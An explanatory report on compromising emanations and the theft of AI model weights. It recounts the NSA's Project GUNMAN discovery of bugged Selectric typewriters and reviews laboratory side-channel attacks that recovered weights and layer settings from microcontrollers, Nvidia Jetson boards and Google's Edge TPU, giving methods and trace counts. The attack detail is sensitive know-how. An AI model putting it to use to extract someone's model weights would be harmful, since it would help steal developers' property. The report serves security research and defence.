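# Physical emanations and the theft of AI model weights: from the bugged IBM Selectric to the data centre

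## What leaks from a machine, and what a thief of model weights needs

Compromising emanations are signals that electronic equipment gives off unintentionally and that an outsider can use to reconstruct the data inside it. They can be radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, heat or small changes in power draw. The US government has guarded against them, on and off, since the Second World War. Its code name for the problem, TEMPEST, is now also the common name for the protective standards. For decades the data at stake were diplomatic and military messages. In one notorious case, Soviet agents stole messages by bugging IBM Selectric typewriters in American diplomatic offices between 1976 and 1984.

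The same worry now extends to artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and a leading developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce one set. The chips that run such models, called accelerators (most commonly graphics processors, or GPUs), process the weights continuously in data centres that draw power and give off heat on an industrial scale. Anyone who could read the weights from outside would have the model without breaking into a computer network.

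### Why working circuits give off signals

A chip consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A transistor switches when charge moves onto or off a part of it called the gate. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that this movement uses power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The current a chip draws at any instant is roughly the sum of the currents drawn by the transistors that are switching.

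The number of transistors that switch depends on both the operation and the numbers involved. Adding two numbers uses different circuitry from fetching one from storage. Kocher and colleagues note that adding the bytes 167 and 185 may well flip more transistors than adding 1 and 0, since the first pair contains ten 1s in binary and the second only one. The operation usually has a much larger effect than the numbers. Changing the task alters the power consumption of whole regions of a chip for a comparatively long time, whereas changing one number affects a few transistors for about a billionth of a second. An outsider can therefore learn what kind of work a machine is doing far more easily than which numbers it is working on.

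A current also creates a magnetic field around its wire. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) gives the field strength around a long straight wire as H = I/(2πr), where I is the current and r the distance, so doubling the distance halves the field. In a real circuit the current has to return to its source, and when the outgoing and returning wires lie side by side, their fields mostly cancel. The remaining field still carries the same data-dependent signal as the supply current, according to IEEE's overview *Side-channel Attacks*, and a probe held close to a chip can pick out the signal from a single block, whereas a measurement at the power lead gives only the total.

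A changing current makes sound wherever it moves something, such as a relay contact in an old cipher machine, a coil or capacitor in a modern power supply, or a fan. Most of the electricity ends up as heat, but metal and cooling water warm slowly. Temperature therefore follows the average workload over seconds or minutes, which smooths out the quick variations that might distinguish one number from another.

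These signals can also travel along wires and pipes. *TEMPEST*, a 1972 account by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, said radio emissions could travel half a mile or more in some cases, and a mile or more where nearby power lines, telephone lines or water pipes picked them up. Those figures do not apply to chips, because they come from electromechanical machines, whose relays switched far larger currents than a transistor does.

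A signal changes in character as well as strength with distance. In the near field, the region very close to a source, electric and magnetic fields vary sharply from place to place. In the far field, further off, the energy travels as radio waves. The transition is gradual. Kuhn, writing about transmitting antennas, puts the boundary at typically less than one wavelength. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses a textbook formula that also accounts for the source's size: R = 2D²/λ, where D is the source's largest dimension and λ the wavelength. By that formula, the boundary for a circuit board 30 centimetres across, radiating at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, is 1.8 metres away. In practice, near-field work uses a probe almost touching the chip, and far-field work uses an antenna.

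Distance, walls and filters weaken a signal. Engineers call this attenuation and measure it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power, 20 a hundredfold drop and 30 a thousandfold drop.

### Noise, and how repetition overcomes it

A trace is a recording of power draw or magnetic field during one run of a computation. Most of a trace is useless to a thief because it comes from other circuits, interference and the imprecision of the instrument. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the informative part with that of everything else.

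Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smart card, the kind of chip found in a bank card, while it encrypted data. They sorted the traces by the value of a single bit inside the computation. When the card computed that bit, the average reading was 116.9 units if the bit was 1 and 121.9 if it was 0. Individual readings scattered by about 10 units either way, so nobody could determine the bit from one trace. But the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Across 2,000 readings it falls to about 0.2 units, which makes a gap of 5 unmistakable. By the same arithmetic, detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many traces.

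Correlation analysis uses this to recover a secret number. Suppose someone wants to know which of five shift rotas a nurse works, and has only the nightly readings of the electricity meter for her whole apartment building. Each rota predicts which nights she is at home with the lights on. One night's reading can't identify her rota, because the other tenants' electricity use hides hers. But over several hundred nights, the readings will be slightly higher on average on the nights that the true rota predicts she is home, and the four false rotas will fit less well. The rotas stand for guesses at the secret number, the readings for traces, and the other tenants' electricity use for noise.

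In an AI model, the secret numbers are the weights. The attacker's predictions depend on the model's inputs, so Horvath and colleagues assume the attacker knows them. That assumption is reasonable for someone who owns the device but harder to justify for a stranger outside a data centre. A GPU also runs its work in groups of 32 parallel threads, with many groups active at once, so each weight's small contribution to the signal is mixed with many others.

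### Side channels, covert channels and implants

A side channel is an unintended physical effect of a computation from which an observer can infer secret data. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives variations in power consumption and electromagnetic emanations as examples. Nobody has tampered with the machine, so the observer can use only what it happens to emit. The NSA's 1972 account describes an early case from the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that an encryption device caused spikes on an instrument in a distant part of the lab. To convince a sceptical army, Bell engineers sat in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a military cipher centre, and recorded signals for an hour. Within three or four hours they had produced about 75% of the text the centre was encrypting.

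NIST's *covert channel* entry requires two cooperating parties who pass information in breach of a system's security policy. In the study of emanations, the sender is typically a planted program that makes the machine's hardware vary its emissions in a pattern, and the receiver is outside. The program can use a strong, slow and repetitive pattern, which makes reception much easier. The thief's main difficulty is then getting the program onto the machine and giving it access to the secret.

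An implant is a component that someone has secretly added to the equipment. It may sense, transmit, or do both. According to the NSA's history of the discovery, the Selectric bug sensed the magnetic disturbances that each keystroke caused and radioed the results to a nearby listening post.

The sensor in the typewriters sat inside the casing, beside the moving parts, and the bug transmitted a signal designed to be picked up across the street. The typewriters therefore don't prove that an antenna at that distance can read an unmodified machine. Varick Street is a much better precedent for natural leakage. The defences also differ. Shielding and distance weaken a side channel, and controlling the software keeps out the sender of a covert channel. Only inspecting the hardware, or controlling who handles it in transit, deals with an implant at its source.

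Security researchers also use "side channel" for attacks in which one program gets information about another through hardware they share, for instance by measuring how fast memory responds. The thief must run code on the same machine but needs no sensor or physical access.

### What weights and architecture are, and where they sit

A current AI model is a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The model's architecture specifies the kinds of layer, their sizes and their order, but not the values of the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember after leaving a company, while the weights of leading models take up terabytes.

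A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory again. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a proposal for new memory hardware, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, where the processor reads all 140 gigabytes to generate a single token. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, is much bigger, with 670 gigabytes of weights according to *BOOST* (2026), a study of memory access on GPUs, but models of its type use only part of their weights for any one token.

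On a GPU, those weights normally sit in stacks of memory beside the processor and cross a short stretch of wiring on every pass. Other designs shorten this distance. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes Cerebras's accelerators, each a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, which keep the weights in memory spread among the processing cores.

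This constant re-reading helps a listener, because the same weights pass through the same circuits repeatedly, and repetition allows averaging to reduce noise. But enormous numbers of weights pass through at once, and a model contains so many that even a steady leak might take impractically long to reveal them all.

### What the thief might want

An exact copy, correct to the last bit, is the most ambitious aim, but it leaves the thief little further work. RAND lists only two other needs: computing power to run the model, whose cost it put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Sometimes the thief needs to steal only a small part of the weights. Many companies start from a public model, which the thief can download, and adjust it with a method called low-rank adaptation, which, as Horvath and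 colleagues note, changes only a small subset of the weights.

Many thieves would settle for an approximate copy that works. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing in Computer Architecture Today in 2026, calls exact recovery of large models practically impossible with existing side-channel attacks, and argues that a realistic attacker wants a model that gives the same outputs on the inputs that matter to him. Partial knowledge of the weights could help him train such a copy, though he may not have the data. In simulations, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) needed orders of magnitude fewer traces for an approximate copy than for an exact one. They worked with image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model has a far wider range of behaviour to preserve, so it is unclear how rough a copy could be and still be worth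 stealing.

The architecture alone has value for a competitor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats design know-how as a commercial and strategic asset. The architecture is also the easiest thing to infer from physical signals, because the sequence and duration of operations reveal it more than the data does. But a spy has little need to capture those signals, since some of this know-how, according to the same work, can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen.

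The last possibility is to steal a decryption key. Developers can store weights in encrypted form, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how a model's owner can release the key only after verifying the hardware that will run the model. A common type of key is 128 bits long, while the 140-gigabyte model is more than a trillion bits, and researchers have been recovering keys through side channels since the 1990s. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of RAND's work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions using side channels to obtain the key to the weights. The thief would still have to get the encrypted file another way. Encryption also leaves a gap, because weights produce emanations while in use, and the chip that Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) designed and describe in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* keeps models encrypted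 only when they are not in use.

How close a thief can get affects all of these aims. Qaiss and colleagues focus on edge devices, small computers that run a model outside a data centre, in cameras, drones or cars. The owner of such a device can open the case and record as many traces as they have time for. In a data centre, fences, walls and thousands of other busy chips stand between the thief and the target chip.

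### What each kind of evidence can settle

A declassified case history, such as the NSA's account of the typewriters, shows what a capable state did against a real target for years. It cannot show how well the technique would work against a different machine, and it does not always show how valuable the theft was. In the typewriter case, investigators were never able to trace who had used the bugged machines.

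Laboratory experiments test whether a particular device leaks. Horvath and colleagues, for example, took near-field measurements of a small Nvidia computer with its silicon exposed, running a two-layer network. A positive result proves that the leak exists under those conditions but leaves open whether anyone could exploit it from outside a locked hall. Measurements at working facilities show how much of a chip's activity can still be detected after the signal passes through power supplies and cooling equipment, but usually not whether that signal contains information about the weights.

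Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with a perfect, noise-free view of the leak. An attack that fails under those conditions will also fail with real instruments, though this rules out only the method simulated. A simulated attack that succeeds is much less informative, because real measurements are noisy.

Expert judgement is useful because it can draw on secret operations that no published study covers, but outsiders therefore cannot check it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including side-channel attacks such as TEMPEST. Side-channel attacks were among the methods whose feasibility the specialists disagreed about most.

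## The bugged typewriters in Moscow, 1976–1984

In 1984, in a secret operation called Project GUNMAN, the NSA took the electronic equipment out of the American embassy in Moscow and searched it for Soviet bugs. The main declassified account is Sharon Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012). Maneki was a historian at the agency, and her admiration for its managers should be discounted somewhat, but her technical details come from the reports and recollections of the engineers who took the bugs apart.

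### A warning from an ally

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. Maneki doesn't name the government, but it was probably France. The Washington Post's *SOVIETS SPIED ON EMBASSY, FRENCH SAY* (1985) reports that the magazine Le Point had published a message from the French embassy in Moscow, dated 11 January 1983. In it, the embassy reported bugs in all its teleprinters, which sent and printed telegraph messages. The French had installed them between October 1976 and February 1977, just as the first bugged typewriter reached the Americans.

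NSA analysts examined the ally's bug and were impressed. A person with no technical training could install it quickly, it worked by radio and remote control, and an ordinary search would probably miss it even if the searcher took the machine apart. Making its components required a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed the Soviets had built more than one.

Walter Deeley, who ran the NSA's communications security branch, wanted to replace the embassy's equipment and examine the old machines in the United States. The NSA could search more thoroughly at home, and the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs. President Reagan authorised the plan in February 1984. Very few people knew about it. The ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note and told his staff they were getting an upgrade.

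### Ten tons in, eleven tons out

Deeley allowed 100 days to replace almost everything in the building that plugged into a wall. The embassy had no central inventory, and its equipment diagrams often didn't match the machines it had received. Typewriters were the worst problem, because the embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics that would run on Soviet mains power and the NSA could find only 50. The agency replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices and left the rest.

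Before shipping the new equipment, NSA staff X-rayed and dismantled every item and recorded its details, so that they could spot changes if it later came back for inspection. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering, sealed the machines in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, and fastened the crate wrapping with staples that carried microscopic marks. The shipment left in May 1984. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets turned off the power to the embassy lift, supposedly for maintenance, so the team had to carry most of the equipment by hand, about 10 tons in and 11 tons out, through corridors 36 inches wide. As far as the NSA could tell, nobody interfered with any of it.

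About 25 people then searched the old equipment at Fort Meade, the agency's headquarters in Maryland, working partly in trailers. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with one of a clean machine. They started with the cipher equipment, where many of them expected to find a bug. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found one.

On the evening of Monday 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits near the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about the find, because some typewriters now had a memory, which would explain extra circuits. The location convinced them, because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, where a typewriter had no use for them. The technician attributed his find to luck. One analyst had been discouraging the wide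 use of X-rays, because the team had used 10,000 sheets of film at a time when Polaroid made about 3,000 a year. That analyst agreed afterwards that nothing else would have revealed the bug.

Six of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow contained bugs. The NSA trained inspectors from other agencies, who found seven more at the embassy and three at the American consulate in Leningrad. The swap alone would have left more than half of the Moscow bugs in place.

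### How the bug read the keys

In most typewriters, each key swung its own metal arm against the ribbon. The Selectric instead had all its characters on a small ball, which tilted and turned to the right one before striking. Crypto Museum's web page *IBM Selectric Bug* explains that the ball had four rows of 22 characters on the Selectric II. Two metal arms set the tilt and four set the rotation. Each arm (Maneki calls them bails) either moved or stayed still, so each keystroke in effect produced a six-bit number, which was all the Soviets needed to read to identify the character.

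The Soviets replaced the typewriter's six arms with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced the support bar next to the tips with a hollow one containing the electronics. When an arm moved, its magnet disturbed the field around it, and a magnetometer (a sensor that measures magnetic fields) inside the bar picked up the change. The circuits converted the pattern into digital form, compressed it into a four-bit word and stored it. After every eight words, a transmitter in the bar sent them to a nearby listening post in a single 32-bit burst, at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz. A fast typist, at five characters a second, would have triggered a burst about every second and a half.

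Six bits allow 64 patterns but four bits allow only 16, so some characters must have shared a code. Maneki doesn't describe the scheme. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the others shared. Whatever the scheme, the Soviets had to work out the text from context, and NSA analysts used the laws of probability to reconstruct how the Soviets probably did it. For example, if C and V shared a code, anyone who received S, E, the shared code, R, E, T would choose C to make SECRET.

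The bug also missed anything that didn't move the ball, including spaces, tabs and backspaces. It missed hyphens too, because the hyphen was at the ball's resting position. Crypto Museum adds that the bug could not detect the shift key, so capitals arrived as small letters and brackets as digits. By the museum's reckoning, "(room A-23)" would have come out as "8rooma239", even before the compression to four bits made the text more ambiguous.

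When the story broke in 1985, an expert told Discover magazine that the typewriter's ball took a different time to reach each character, so a simple microphone in the room could pick up the sound of typing and a computer could work out the text from the intervals. An NSA engineer who had helped take the bug apart told Maneki that it used neither sound nor timing. The bug relied on magnets that the Soviets had put in the typewriter, rather than on a side channel like the one the expert described.

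### Sixteen machines over eight years

The 16 bugs were in 12 Selectric II and four Selectric III typewriters. NSA engineers counted five generations of the bug. Three ran on batteries (eight, nine or ten, depending on the generation). The other two drew mains power and signalled whether the typewriter was on. The sequence below combines Maneki's delivery dates with Crypto Museum's figures for Leningrad.

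| Shipped | City | Bugged machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | mains |

Only one machine fits the usual summary that the Soviets read the embassy's typewriters for eight years. Until February 1982, Moscow had four of the bugs that the searchers later found, and the last four arrived about six months before the discovery. The count for the early years may be too low because the search covered only typewriters still in use in 1984.

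The Soviets most likely installed the bugs while their customs officers held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install one. Maneki found no sign that any American had helped. According to Crypto Museum, the typewriters travelled by ordinary freight with the office furniture, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, could have picked out the ones worth bugging by looking for TEMPEST modifications, which protected machines that would handle secrets against natural leakage.

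### Why inspectors missed it

American inspectors looked for hidden transmitters with spectrum analysers, which show the energy at each radio frequency. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bugs' radio bursts were too short for it to register. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were in the building. They chose frequencies in the band used by their television stations so that the broadcasts would hide the bursts. Maneki thinks a newer analyser, which could add up energy over time, might have detected a bug, but only if the typewriter and the bug were both on and the operator had tuned to the right band.

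A nonlinear detector can find electronic circuits even when they are switched off, by picking up the harmonics, or multiples of a radio frequency, that they produce. The bug's designers had filtered these out, and Maneki concludes that they knew how the Americans searched. Opening the typewriter didn't help much, because the bar that hid the bug looked like solid metal.

The best chance to find the bugs came in 1978, when a technician examined the embassy's typewriters. He assumed any bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the capacitor that starts the motor. Maneki explains that the bugs at that time ran on batteries, so those parts were unaltered. This can't be the whole explanation, because by her chronology a mains-powered bug had gone to Moscow the previous November. She doesn't say how that one went undetected.

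In May of the same year the Americans found an antenna inside a chimney of the embassy. Matlock (1978), then in charge of the embassy, described it in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* as similar to a Soviet television antenna, with cables running down the shaft and into a Soviet building at basement level. In a second telegram he reported a tunnel fitted with trip wires and asked whether his people could cut samples from the cables that night so that technicians could work out the system's purpose. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Vance (1978) recorded an oral protest to the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, who said he had no information but would look into it.

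American intelligence never established the antenna's purpose. Crypto Museum says it was cut for 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three bands the typewriter bugs used, and suggests that it relayed the weak signals of the early battery models to the listening post. That would explain both finds, but it is still a guess. Eric Haseltine, a former research director at the NSA, makes the antenna the starting point of his book *The Spy in Moscow Station*. He drew heavily on interviews with Charles Gandy, an NSA technical officer, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019).

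The Soviets' own habits were another clue. They forbade their staff to type classified documents on electric typewriters. They sent manual typewriters for that work to their embassies in diplomatic pouches and kept them in sealed containers. The State Department took no steps to protect its own typewriters.

In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, and a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. According to the NSA's 1972 TEMPEST history, the agency's specialists were already asking what such devices could pick up from the cipher machines below. Maneki writes that before GUNMAN the United States believed the Soviets had bugged the embassy only with microphones, which is hard to accept for the NSA itself. But nobody seems to have asked what the Soviets could pick up from typewriters, which handled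 the same secrets before they were encrypted.

### What the Soviets learned

Nobody has publicly established what the Soviets read. The FBI tried to find out when each bugged typewriter had arrived, which office it had been in and who had used it. But the State Department routinely destroyed the inventory records every two years, and the staff responsible for them changed posts about as often. Without knowing who had used a machine, investigators could not tell whether it had been used for routine memos or secret reports.

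Maneki nevertheless calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets. She may have had evidence that remains secret. NSA has released, with deletions, an earlier, classified version of her history, *Learning from the Enemy*. Its notes list a State Department damage assessment dated 11 July 1985, but the passage that refers to it is missing.

The United States responded mainly by securing equipment in transit. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack all the machines it sent abroad for handling unencrypted text. The NSA expanded its work on tamper-evident packaging and began training the people who used it. An NSA chemist's visit to a naval ship in 1984 had shown why they needed training. The ship's cipher keys came in a tamper-proof canister packed in plastic bags, which an officer told her were excellent for storing fish bait. He had taken all the keys out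 of the canister at once, which removed the protection.

### Machines that leaked without a bug

Bell Laboratories engineers had read the 131-B2, a wartime encryption mixer, from across Varick Street without using magnets or a hidden transmitter. According to the NSA's TEMPEST history, Bell then proposed shielding the machine, filtering the wires connected to it, and masking its signals with others. It built a modified version with shielding and filtering, but the army rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach.

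The army instead advised commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around each communications centre. Bell's engineers had succeeded from about 80 feet away, which would have been well outside such a zone.

After the war the people involved returned to civilian life, the files were dispersed or destroyed, and the problem was apparently forgotten. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 on the same model, and read the original text from about a quarter of a mile along the signal line. Filters mostly stopped the leak along the wires but not the radio emissions. A new rule required signals-intelligence stations to control 200 feet in every direction, to run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would mask one another, or to get a waiver. The NSA acknowledges in its account that the 200 feet was arbitrary, and was the largest zone that most stations could manage.

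The agency then tested its other cipher machines, and every one radiated. Fixes often failed. For example, engineers modified teletypes to produce one spike per character instead of five, but the spike's size varied with the character, so analysts could still read the text quickly. Microphones could also pick up usable machine sounds inside a room, and soundproofing tiles made this easier by reducing echoes.

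Others seem to have known of the problem too. In 1962 an American officer in Japan noticed an antenna concealed under the eaves of a hospital carport, about 100 feet from his small cipher centre. Another antenna on the hospital roof pointed straight at the centre. The one under the eaves disappeared overnight. Somebody had apparently been listening, but the NSA's account doesn't record whether they managed to read anything.

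Wim van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) showed that a household television could read such signals, which people outside government had assumed took very sophisticated equipment. Van Eck worked for the Dutch post and telephone company, whose radio inspectors had received complaints from people whose televisions were picking up information from a nearby travel agency. The computer screens of the time were cathode-ray tubes, which needed a picture signal of several hundred volts. The signal they radiated closely resembled a television broadcast, and a screen redrew its picture dozens of times a second, so a listener received the same page repeatedly. An add-on costing about $15 could hold the stolen picture steady.

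Van Eck got a clear picture from about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. His better-known figure of 1 kilometre is an estimate for screens in plastic cases. It assumes a better antenna and reception at the frequencies where the screen radiated most strongly. None of the screens he tested exceeded the limits then proposed for radio interference, so a product could meet those limits and still reveal what it displayed.

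He also tried it from a car parked outside an office building, where he photographed text from a word processor inside. In February 1985 he repeated the experiment in London for a BBC programme, using a van with a 10-metre mast. Many people watched in broad daylight, and nobody asked what he was doing. Crowding terminals together gave little protection, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies and a listener could pick one out. This casts doubt on the 1951 idea of hiding a machine among ten others, at least for screens.

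### How far these cases reach

The mixer and the screens were easy targets in ways that an AI accelerator is not. The mixer handled one character at a time, and the screens repeatedly drew the same picture at high voltage. An accelerator mixes the signals of many weights at a far lower voltage, and neither case shows whether anyone could separate those signals.

GUNMAN is useful mainly as evidence about the attacker. It shows that a capable state was willing to intercept equipment in transit, manufacture circuits for one model of typewriter, design them to evade the inspectors' instruments and keep improving them for years. A company that buys accelerators through long supply chains has reason to take that seriously, and the NSA's experience suggests that inspecting the accelerators would require trusted images of clean hardware for comparison.

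But the typewriters had very little to send. At four bits a character, a 2,000-character page comes to 1 kilobyte. The 70-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 140 gigabytes, as much as 140 million such pages, and the Selectric bug would have needed nearly 1,800 years to transmit it at a fast typist's pace. A modern component planted in a chip could send data far faster, but it would lose the advantage of transmitting only 32 bits at a time.

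One case also can't show how common such operations are. The Americans searched because an ally warned them, and even then the technician who found the first bug thought he could easily have missed it. There is even less published evidence of spying through natural leakage. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that there are few published cases in which an attacker gained any practical benefit from emanations. The Varick Street and BBC experiments don't count, because the people who ran them wanted to prove that a danger existed. But intelligence services rarely publish their successes, so the shortage of examples is only weak evidence that the method is rare.

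## Laboratory experiments with a probe at the chip

Since 2018 several university groups have published experiments in which they held a sensor on or beside a chip while it ran an AI model, and worked out parts of the model from the readings. They owned the chips, usually knew or chose the inputs, and could repeat a computation as often as they liked. These conditions favour the attacker, so the groups' failures are as informative as their successes.

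### Microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) attacked small trained networks running on an 8-bit and a 32-bit microcontroller. Microcontrollers are the cheap single-chip computers found in fitness trackers and household appliances. Their attacker knew nothing about the network or its training data, but could feed it inputs and record the chip's emanations.

A microcontroller does one operation at a time, so the network's layout showed up almost directly in the traces. Each neuron appeared as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, the step that reshapes the neuron's result before passing it on. The researchers could tell the activation functions apart by their timing, since the simplest took about 6 microseconds and another common one about 190. To recover the weights, they used correlation analysis, comparing the readings with predictions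 based on the number of 1s in the product of each guessed weight and the known input. They used about 1,000 traces for each weight. Once they had one layer, they could calculate the inputs to the next and repeat the process.

The copies were not exact, because the method recovered each weight only to within 0.01. *BlackJack* (2023), a proposal for a protected chip whose designers repeated the attack, reports that the stolen networks nonetheless lost less than 1% of their classification accuracy. When the protected chip shuffled the order of its multiplications, the accuracy of one stolen network was only 11.7%.

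Batina and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on both chips, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

Later work leaves little doubt that 32-bit chips can leak weights. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight from such a chip. They first recorded 50,000 power traces with known weights to learn how the chip's power draw responded to different numbers, then attacked a weight they treated as unknown. The attack succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263 or more.

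This result is narrow, because the network had only 67 weights and Fillo and colleagues attacked just the first, which they had set to 1.43 by hand. They practised on the same board they attacked, and the board sent a signal at the start of each run. They also left the floating-point circuitry unused, so the chip worked through each multiplication in many small steps, which probably gave them more to measure. When they used the traces in the order they had recorded them, the attack needed 446 instead of 263, and until then it kept choosing a value 256 times too small.

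### Weights from a graphics processor

A GPU is a much harder target because it runs many threads at once and their timing varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, which as far as they knew had not been done before. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They attacked two edge devices, the Nvidia Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed a probe beside the chip.

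A neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs, and the chip does this by keeping a running total. Each change in the total depends on only one weight or a few, so an attacker does not have to guess all the weights in the sum at once, which would be impossible. An attacker who knows the total so far and the next input can guess the next weight, test the guess against the traces and move on. One wrong weight, however, would make the later guesses unreliable.

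The target was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition model. On the Jetson Nano, which stored each weight in 16 bits, BarraCUDA reports recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers and plots the process for a handful of them. The attack needed up to 20 million traces, which took 10 days to record. On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, the team recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. Each weight needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

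The Orin Nano attack stopped at the first layer because each change in the second layer's running total depended on four weights, which raised the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Even the first layer was easier to attack than usual because the team gave it black-and-white images with a single channel. EfficientNet normally takes three colour channels, which would have mixed three weights together.

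Once the traces were ready, recovering each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computing. A model of this kind has millions of weights, and at that rate a single machine would need more than 11 years for each million, but the work can easily be divided among many machines. The team concludes that it lacked the resources to extract the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. Qaiss and colleagues, who re-examined the attack in simulation, argue that it is harder than it looks.

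The team also assumed, with some justification, that the attacker already knew the model's architecture. Maia, Xiao and colleagues had earlier read details of a network's layout with a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable, and *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), also by the BarraCUDA team, used timing and emanations to tell architectures apart. But Kurian and colleagues object that the latter method works only if the victim's model is one the attacker already knows.

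### Layer settings from Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, tried to recover the architecture of models they had not seen before. The models ran on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices, whose internal design Google keeps secret. For each layer of the victim's model, they ran possible layers on the same device, recorded the signal each one gave off, and chose the closest match. Checking up to 5,530 possibilities took about three hours per layer, so the largest model they tried, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

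The attack recovered the layer settings of 18 real vision models, such as each layer's type and size, with an average accuracy of 99.91%. It made no errors on 14 of them. A typical mistake was to read a layer of 965 nodes as having 963. The attack needed only one trace for each possible layer, while recovering weights on the Jetson Nano took up to 20 million traces.

The accuracy figure does not cover how the layers connect. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers take in results from more than one earlier layer, and Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess those connections correctly. They had a partial solution for one type of connection, which required switching off parts of the victim's model, and no solution for another type. However, a wrong guess did not stop them from reading the layers that followed.

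Their attacker could also load his own models onto the device, which is realistic for someone who has bought it. They did not try to recover any weights, so a thief would still have to train the copied architecture or obtain the weights some other way. They reported the weakness to Google. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding protection to chips of this kind.

The Edge TPU also leaks its users' inputs, which on such devices may be fingerprints or medical images. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack that recovers these inputs.

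Researchers can also read some details of the hardware's set-up. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) studied a dataflow accelerator, in which all the layers work at once, each on different data. They built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. From a single trace, they could tell with more than 95% accuracy how many calculations ran in parallel and whether the numbers had four or six bits. Averaging four traces raised the accuracy to 100% for both.

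Someone trying to recover weights needs to know such things first, and most studies assume that the attacker already knows them. But Lomet and colleagues chose among only eight configurations, knew the model in advance, and recovered no weights. Their sensor was a circuit on the same FPGA, not a probe held to the chip. An attacker might be able to place such a circuit if a cloud company rented parts of one chip to different customers.

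### Tensor Cores and a language model

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores, but large models depend mainly on its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Several members of the same team attacked Tensor Cores in *Kraken*. Horvath and colleagues worked at close range on an Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network.

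Their main advance was to use the parallel computation instead of treating it as noise. A Tensor Core multiplies one weight by 16 different inputs at about the same moment. Each product adds a little to the signal, so an attacker who predicts the total can account for more of the signal than one who predicts a single product.

*Kraken* gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the millions needed in *BarraCUDA*. This overstates the improvement, because *BarraCUDA* also averaged 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, and the millions were its upper limit. The average therefore fell threefold at most, though *Kraken* attacked busier circuits and ran the chip about 50% faster. In its best published example, the correct weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

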